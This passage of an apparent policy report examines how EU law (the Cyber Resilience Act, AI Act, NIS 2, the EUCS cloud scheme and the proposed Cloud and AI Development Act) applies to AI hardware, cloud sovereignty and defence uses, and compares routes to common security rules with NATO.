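| Situation | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA sells the module to any buyer | Applies to the module | Does not apply to the module, which is not an AI system by itself |
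| The company sells the same drone to farmers and the army | Applies to the drone | Applies to the maker, but not to the army's military use |
| The company makes a hardened version only for the army | Does not apply to that version | Does not apply while every use is military |
| The army lends the hardened version to a civilian rescue service | Probably still does not apply, because nobody has changed the product | Applies to the civilian use |

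In the last case, the AI Act's requirements depend on the system's risk class, and there may be few for a rescue drone. Even so, EU law would cover the AI in the rescue service's drone but not the security of its hardware.

The word "modified" also gives companies an incentive to change the drone's firmware for military customers, because doing so takes that version out of the Cyber Resilience Act, including the duty to provide years of updates. EU lawmakers encouraged governments to ensure the same or better protection for such products, but did not require it. An army that leaves updates out of its contract could therefore get less support than civilian buyers of the unmodified drone.

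### Civilian rules that still affect the armed forces

Civilian law affects armed forces even where it excludes them. *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (Cheverton, 2025) describes three ways this can happen: civilian rules can change which products are on the market, courts can interpret the rules in ways that restrict military users, and compliance can add hidden costs or security risks. Cheverton wrote the study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, and Primer AI, a software company that sells to armed forces, sponsored it.

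The study deliberately leaves out controls on chip production, but the three effects it describes also apply to hardware. Armies benefit if the Cyber Resilience Act leads NVIDIA to extend support for a module they use, but they lose a supplier if compliance costs lead a small maker to withdraw from Europe. A court could bring more military drones under the act by reading "exclusively" narrowly. The act's reporting platform creates a security risk because it collects details of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, some of them in parts that weapons also contain. Cheverton raises a similar concern about public registers of AI models.

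Cheverton's first recommendation is that defence standards follow civilian ones as far as possible, which would reduce costs and let armed forces adopt civilian products faster. The advice is sound for a module like Orin, because a separate military standard would not change the flaws in the shared chip. It is less useful for threats that civilian standards hardly cover, such as an enemy laboratory examining a captured drone.

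NATO is well placed to decide where civilian standards are enough. The Atlantic Council study calls NATO's standardisation office the largest military standards body in the world. But NATO's 32 members decide by consensus, and NATO can't enforce their decisions. Its best means of persuasion is that an army whose equipment doesn't follow the standard may be unable to work with its allies.

### National supervision under NIS 2

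NIS 2, the EU directive on essential services, applies to organisations, so it can cover hardware decisions that product law does not. A hospital under NIS 2 must manage the risks to its systems, including weaknesses at its suppliers, and keep backups. If it ran several departments' AI models on one GPU server with error correction off, the national supervisor could ask it to justify that choice. A European cloud company's supervisor could ask the company to justify a similar choice.

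Under the EU's NIS2 directive, large hospitals are "essential" organisations, which supervisors can inspect at any time. Medium-sized hospitals are usually "important" organisations, where supervisors act only when they have signs of a problem. For essential organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The directive generally leaves out firms with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover of up to €10 million, so many clinics have no duties under it. It covers public telephone networks whatever their size.

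NIS 2 has a third version of the defence exclusion, which covers public bodies that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Governments may also exempt companies that serve only those bodies, so a mobile operator that connects both an army base and a neighbouring town stays under NIS 2.

Because NIS 2 is a directive, each EU country has to turn it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, but in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 governments that they had not reported completing this. A hospital group with branches in several countries could therefore face different duties for identical servers.

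### The dispute over cloud certificates

Europe's longest argument about these powers concerns cloud computing, which many hospitals and ministries use to run AI. Under a 2019 law, the EU can create voluntary certificates with three assurance levels:

- **Basic** covers known, simple risks.
- **Substantial** covers known risks and attackers with limited skills and resources.
- **High** covers state-of-the-art attacks by people with significant skills and resources.

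ENISA published the first draft of its cloud scheme, the EUCS, in December 2020. The draft mainly graded technical security, and an American company could have reached the top level.

#### The sovereignty requirements

France wanted the top level to protect customers from foreign governments as well as hackers. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order American companies to hand over data they control, even if the servers are in Europe. France already had a national certificate, SecNumCloud, that limits foreign ownership. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold at most 24% of the provider, and all such shareholders together may hold at most 39%.

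Later drafts of the EUCS took a similar approach. The 2023 version split the high level in two and reserved the upper part for providers that had their headquarters in the EU, were not effectively controlled by a foreign company, and stored and processed customers' data in the EU. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have taken part only as minority partners of a European company.

| Position | Governments | Companies and other bodies |
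|---|---|---|
| For the requirements | France, with support from Italy and Spain | Airbus, Orange, Deutsche Telekom and European cloud companies such as OVHcloud |
| Against them | The Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland, among others | American cloud companies, and associations of European banks and insurers |

Opponents argued that a political decision did not belong in a technical certificate, and that customers would lose access to some of the best services. The banks' opposition deserves particular attention because they handle sensitive data themselves and have no cloud business to protect. But supporters had identified a real gap, since a provider with excellent defences against hackers can still have to obey an order from the US government.

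Confidential computing is designed to prevent a provider from reading its customers' data, so that it has nothing useful to hand over. But TEE.fail defeated this protection, and the customer would also still have to trust American chip makers.

In March 2024, a new draft of the scheme replaced the sovereignty requirements with a duty to disclose where providers kept data and which countries' laws applied to them. Eighteen European companies objected in April. In June, 26 industry groups asked governments not to discriminate against American providers. France's data protection authority complained in July that the scheme no longer let providers show that they were safe from foreign access. The EU has still not adopted the scheme.

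#### Four new levels

The Commission has since separated technical security from sovereignty. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed in June, describes cybersecurity certificates as unsuited to sovereignty concerns. It would leave technical security to the EUCS, on which work is due to resume, and create four "Union assurance levels" for sovereignty. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria for these levels.

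| Level | Who checks | May a foreign company or state control the provider? | Staff | Cybersecurity certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider | Yes | No citizenship rule | None, but the service must follow state-of-the-art standards |
| 2 | An independent auditor | Yes, if it can't reach the data or disrupt the service | In the EU, and EU citizens if the customer asks | Substantial |
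| 3 | An independent auditor | Only if the Commission has recognised the country's safeguards | EU citizens | Substantial |
| 4 | An independent auditor | No | EU citizens | High |

Until the EU has a cloud scheme, national certificates would count instead. SecNumCloud would therefore keep its influence in France, while a country without its own scheme would have to rely on general evidence of good security.

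Every public body would need at least level 1. Each government would have a year to identify public services that matter for "public order" and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for them. A service that had to change provider would have at most 12 months to do so. A public hospital could fall under these rules, but a private hospital could choose whether to make a similar assessment, unless the Commission later required one.

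The assessments would also cover defence and national security. If a government chose too low a level, the Commission could overrule it through a procedure that gives national representatives some control. Given Article 4(2), governments may well still object that an internal market law should not set how secure a defence ministry's cloud must be.

#### Chips outside the levels

The four levels expressly exclude hardware. A cloud company could reach level 4 without showing who made its chips or whether anyone had tested them for back doors. Public buyers of innovative cloud and AI services would have to give some credit for European technology, including European hardware, but the Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120 (12.5%) for all such factors together. Under the proposal, these factors must not decide the contract.

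The rules cover software, which could rule out the chips anyway. At level 4, a provider must show that no foreign company has effective control over the design and maintenance of its software, including security fixes. Read literally, this excludes any service that runs on NVIDIA's accelerators, because it depends on NVIDIA's drivers. Yet the Commission wants governments to use the highest level for their most critical work, including defence. A buyer could ask for an exception if no suitable alternative existed, and for AI such exceptions might become routine.

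Levels 2 and 3 are more realistic. The provider would have to block remote functions in foreign software that could disrupt the service, have the source code of the software's security-relevant parts audited, and plan how to replace the software if the supplier failed or the supplier's government imposed restrictions. The replacement plan would be the hardest part for AI accelerators.

#### The position in late 2026

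The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes the act as a proposal. It reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Parliament and the national governments must both agree to the proposal, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Some members of Parliament want the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026).

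Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help a European alternative grow. They argue that it treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security problem. The criticism is fair for levels 1 and 2, which the large American companies could probably meet by changing how they operate. Most public services would not need the higher levels, and three foreign companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, by the European Commission's figures.

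### Fears about hardware controlled from abroad

European governments fear losing services as well as data. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* reports that the Commission wants to keep "our most critical and most sensitive data" in Europe. But data stored in Europe are of little use if the service stops. In May 2025, the press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The fear grew in June 2026, when a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission presented its proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*.

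Similar fears about hardware have some basis in tests. In 2025, Oslo's transport company Ruter examined a Chinese electric bus and found that the manufacturer could reach the battery and power controls over the mobile network. In theory, the manufacturer could have stopped the bus, though Ruter found no sign that it had tried to. The connection existed for updates and repairs, which is also why suppliers want access to scanners and base stations.

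No comparable test has shown that an American company can switch off AI accelerators in Europe, and NVIDIA denies having such a switch. The more likely, slower problem is that a US government could put pressure on Europe by restricting new chips, spare parts or software updates. Existing accelerators would keep working, but known flaws would go unrepaired. Stricter security requirements for each chip would not help. A European hospital would need a second supplier, a stock of spares or a way to manage without the AI.

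### What each party wants

| Party | What it mainly wants | What it is likely to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Fast access to commercial chips, and the last word on secret systems | Civilian registers that reveal what they use |
| Hospitals | Equipment that keeps working and has long support | Replacing devices that still treat patients |
| Network operators | The same rules across Europe, and time to adapt | Paying for changes that governments order |
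| Chip makers | One assessment that every country accepts | Source-code inspections and separate national versions |
| Small firms | Cheap assessments and clear instructions | Tiers that only large companies can afford |
| Standards bodies | Time to reach agreement | The Commission writing its own specifications |
| Consumer groups | A strong minimum, with outside tests for products such as toys and cameras | Exemptions that leave the weakest products to households |
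| United States | Keeping advanced chips out of China while selling them to allies | Rules that shut out American companies |

Chip makers and consumer groups seldom agree, but both could accept strong common minimum rules if one assessment were valid in many countries. Hospitals and armed forces both need chips to be supported for far longer than the few years they stay current. Suppliers would have more reason to offer that support if hospitals and armed forces asked for it together.

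Small firms are on both sides of the sovereignty dispute. A small European cloud company would gain customers from strict ownership rules, while a small company that makes diagnostic software may depend on an American cloud and lack the money to switch providers.

The two American aims also conflict. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to work towards security standards in line with US ones, to keep the technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". Europe would thus help to enforce American export policy. But the more control Washington keeps over chips after the sale, without having to consult the countries where they end up, the stronger the case for a European alternative.

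### Practical obstacles

#### Secret evidence

Governments often learn of a threat from intelligence they can't publish. A regulator may then have to raise a product's tier without telling the maker why, and the maker can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. The warnings about cryptography in late 2026 had this problem. Governments can brief cleared staff at a large operator, but small hospitals rarely have cleared staff.

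#### Unequal laboratories

Only a few European countries, chiefly France, Germany and the Netherlands, have long experience of testing how well chips resist skilled attackers. Chipmakers from other countries can apply to laboratories there, but the wait is longer when everyone uses the same ones.

The proposed cloud law could create a similar imbalance. Only the country where a provider has its head office could enforce the sovereignty rules against it. Microsoft and Google run much of their European business from Ireland, and Amazon does the same from Luxembourg, so two small countries might have to supervise cloud services for the whole EU. Authorities in other countries could ask them to investigate and would get an answer within two months.

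#### Different members

All but four of the EU's 27 members (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are also in NATO. Nine NATO members are outside the EU, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Türkiye. These nine have no vote on EU product law, although their companies must follow it to sell in the EU.

NATO and the EU also find it hard to exchange classified information. Cyprus has no security agreement with NATO, and Türkiye, which does not recognise the Cypriot government, opposes giving it classified NATO documents. NATO could therefore share a classified assessment of a risky chip with most EU governments, but not all.

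#### Trade rules

Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised many trading partners fair access to its public contracts. The agreement allows exceptions necessary to protect public order and safety, which is probably why the European Commission ties its higher cloud levels to "public order". That argument is easier to make for an emergency call centre than for hospital catering, so governments would have to choose carefully which services to place at those levels. They can't rely on the "public order" label alone to avoid a dispute with the United States, which is already pressing the EU to weaken its digital rules.

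#### Recognising other countries' tests

Mutual recognition means one country accepts another's certificate without repeating the tests. It already works for simple products. For example, Singapore, Finland and Germany recognise each other's security labels for certain smart-home devices.

Governments are most reluctant to accept each other's security certificates at high assurance levels, where repeating the tests is slowest and most expensive. Under the worldwide arrangement for Common Criteria, countries generally accept foreign certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 for products that follow jointly written requirements. European countries accept higher levels among themselves, now through the EUCC scheme. An American or Japanese hospital could therefore rely on a foreign certificate for an ordinary product, but not automatically for the strongly protected chips that a critical tier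 might require.

### Four routes to agreement

| Route | Who has to comply | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | Everyone who sells the product in the EU | Covers consumers and hospitals alike | Slow, and excludes defence |
| NATO standards that civilians later adopt | Members that choose to apply them | Tested in demanding conditions | No legal force for civilian products |
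| Joint procurement | Suppliers that want the contract | Can require features the law does not | Covers only the buyers that take part |
| Mutual recognition | Authorities that sign the agreement | Avoids repeated tests | Works best at low levels |

EU law has the widest reach but takes years to take effect. The Commission proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in September 2022, and it will not fully apply until December 2027. Chips change faster than that, so a law that named particular features could be out of date before it applied.

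Military standards have sometimes spread to civilian industry. NATO's quality-control rules from the late 1960s influenced a British standard of 1979, which became the basis for the ISO 9000 series in 1987. Factories and hospitals worldwide now use that series. But the process took about two decades, and the rules covered how to run a factory, which was not secret. NATO could share its methods for grading exposed equipment in the same way, but probably not its emission limits.

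Joint procurement is quicker because the buyers can write their conditions into the next contract. The EU's SAFE programme, adopted in May 2025, offers governments €150 billion in loans for defence purchases, mostly joint ones. In products bought with these loans, components from outside the EU, Ukraine and a few associated countries may make up no more than 35% of component costs. For more complex equipment, including military AI and larger drones, the supplier must also be free to change the design and replace parts that a foreign government restricts.

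The second condition is a much better test of dependence. Suppose a €50,000 drone contains a €1,000 American AI module. The module is only 2% of the cost, so the drone easily passes the 35% test, even if it can't fly without the module. The freedom to replace parts addresses this dependence directly, but it doesn't apply to small drones, which are the most likely to use a cheap commercial module.

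Hospitals and telephone companies could copy this approach. The proposed cloud law would let the Commission buy cloud and AI services for public bodies in several countries at once, which would give a small hospital some of the bargaining power of a large one. At their 2025 summit, NATO members agreed to spend up to 1.5% of national income a year on areas such as protecting critical infrastructure and networks, so spending on the security of hospitals or base stations might also count towards that target.

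Mutual recognition could then make such purchases cheaper. If ten countries wanted the same tamper-resistant module, one evaluation they all trusted would cost much less than ten. They would first have to agree on what the laboratory should test, and a joint contract would give them a practical reason to do so.
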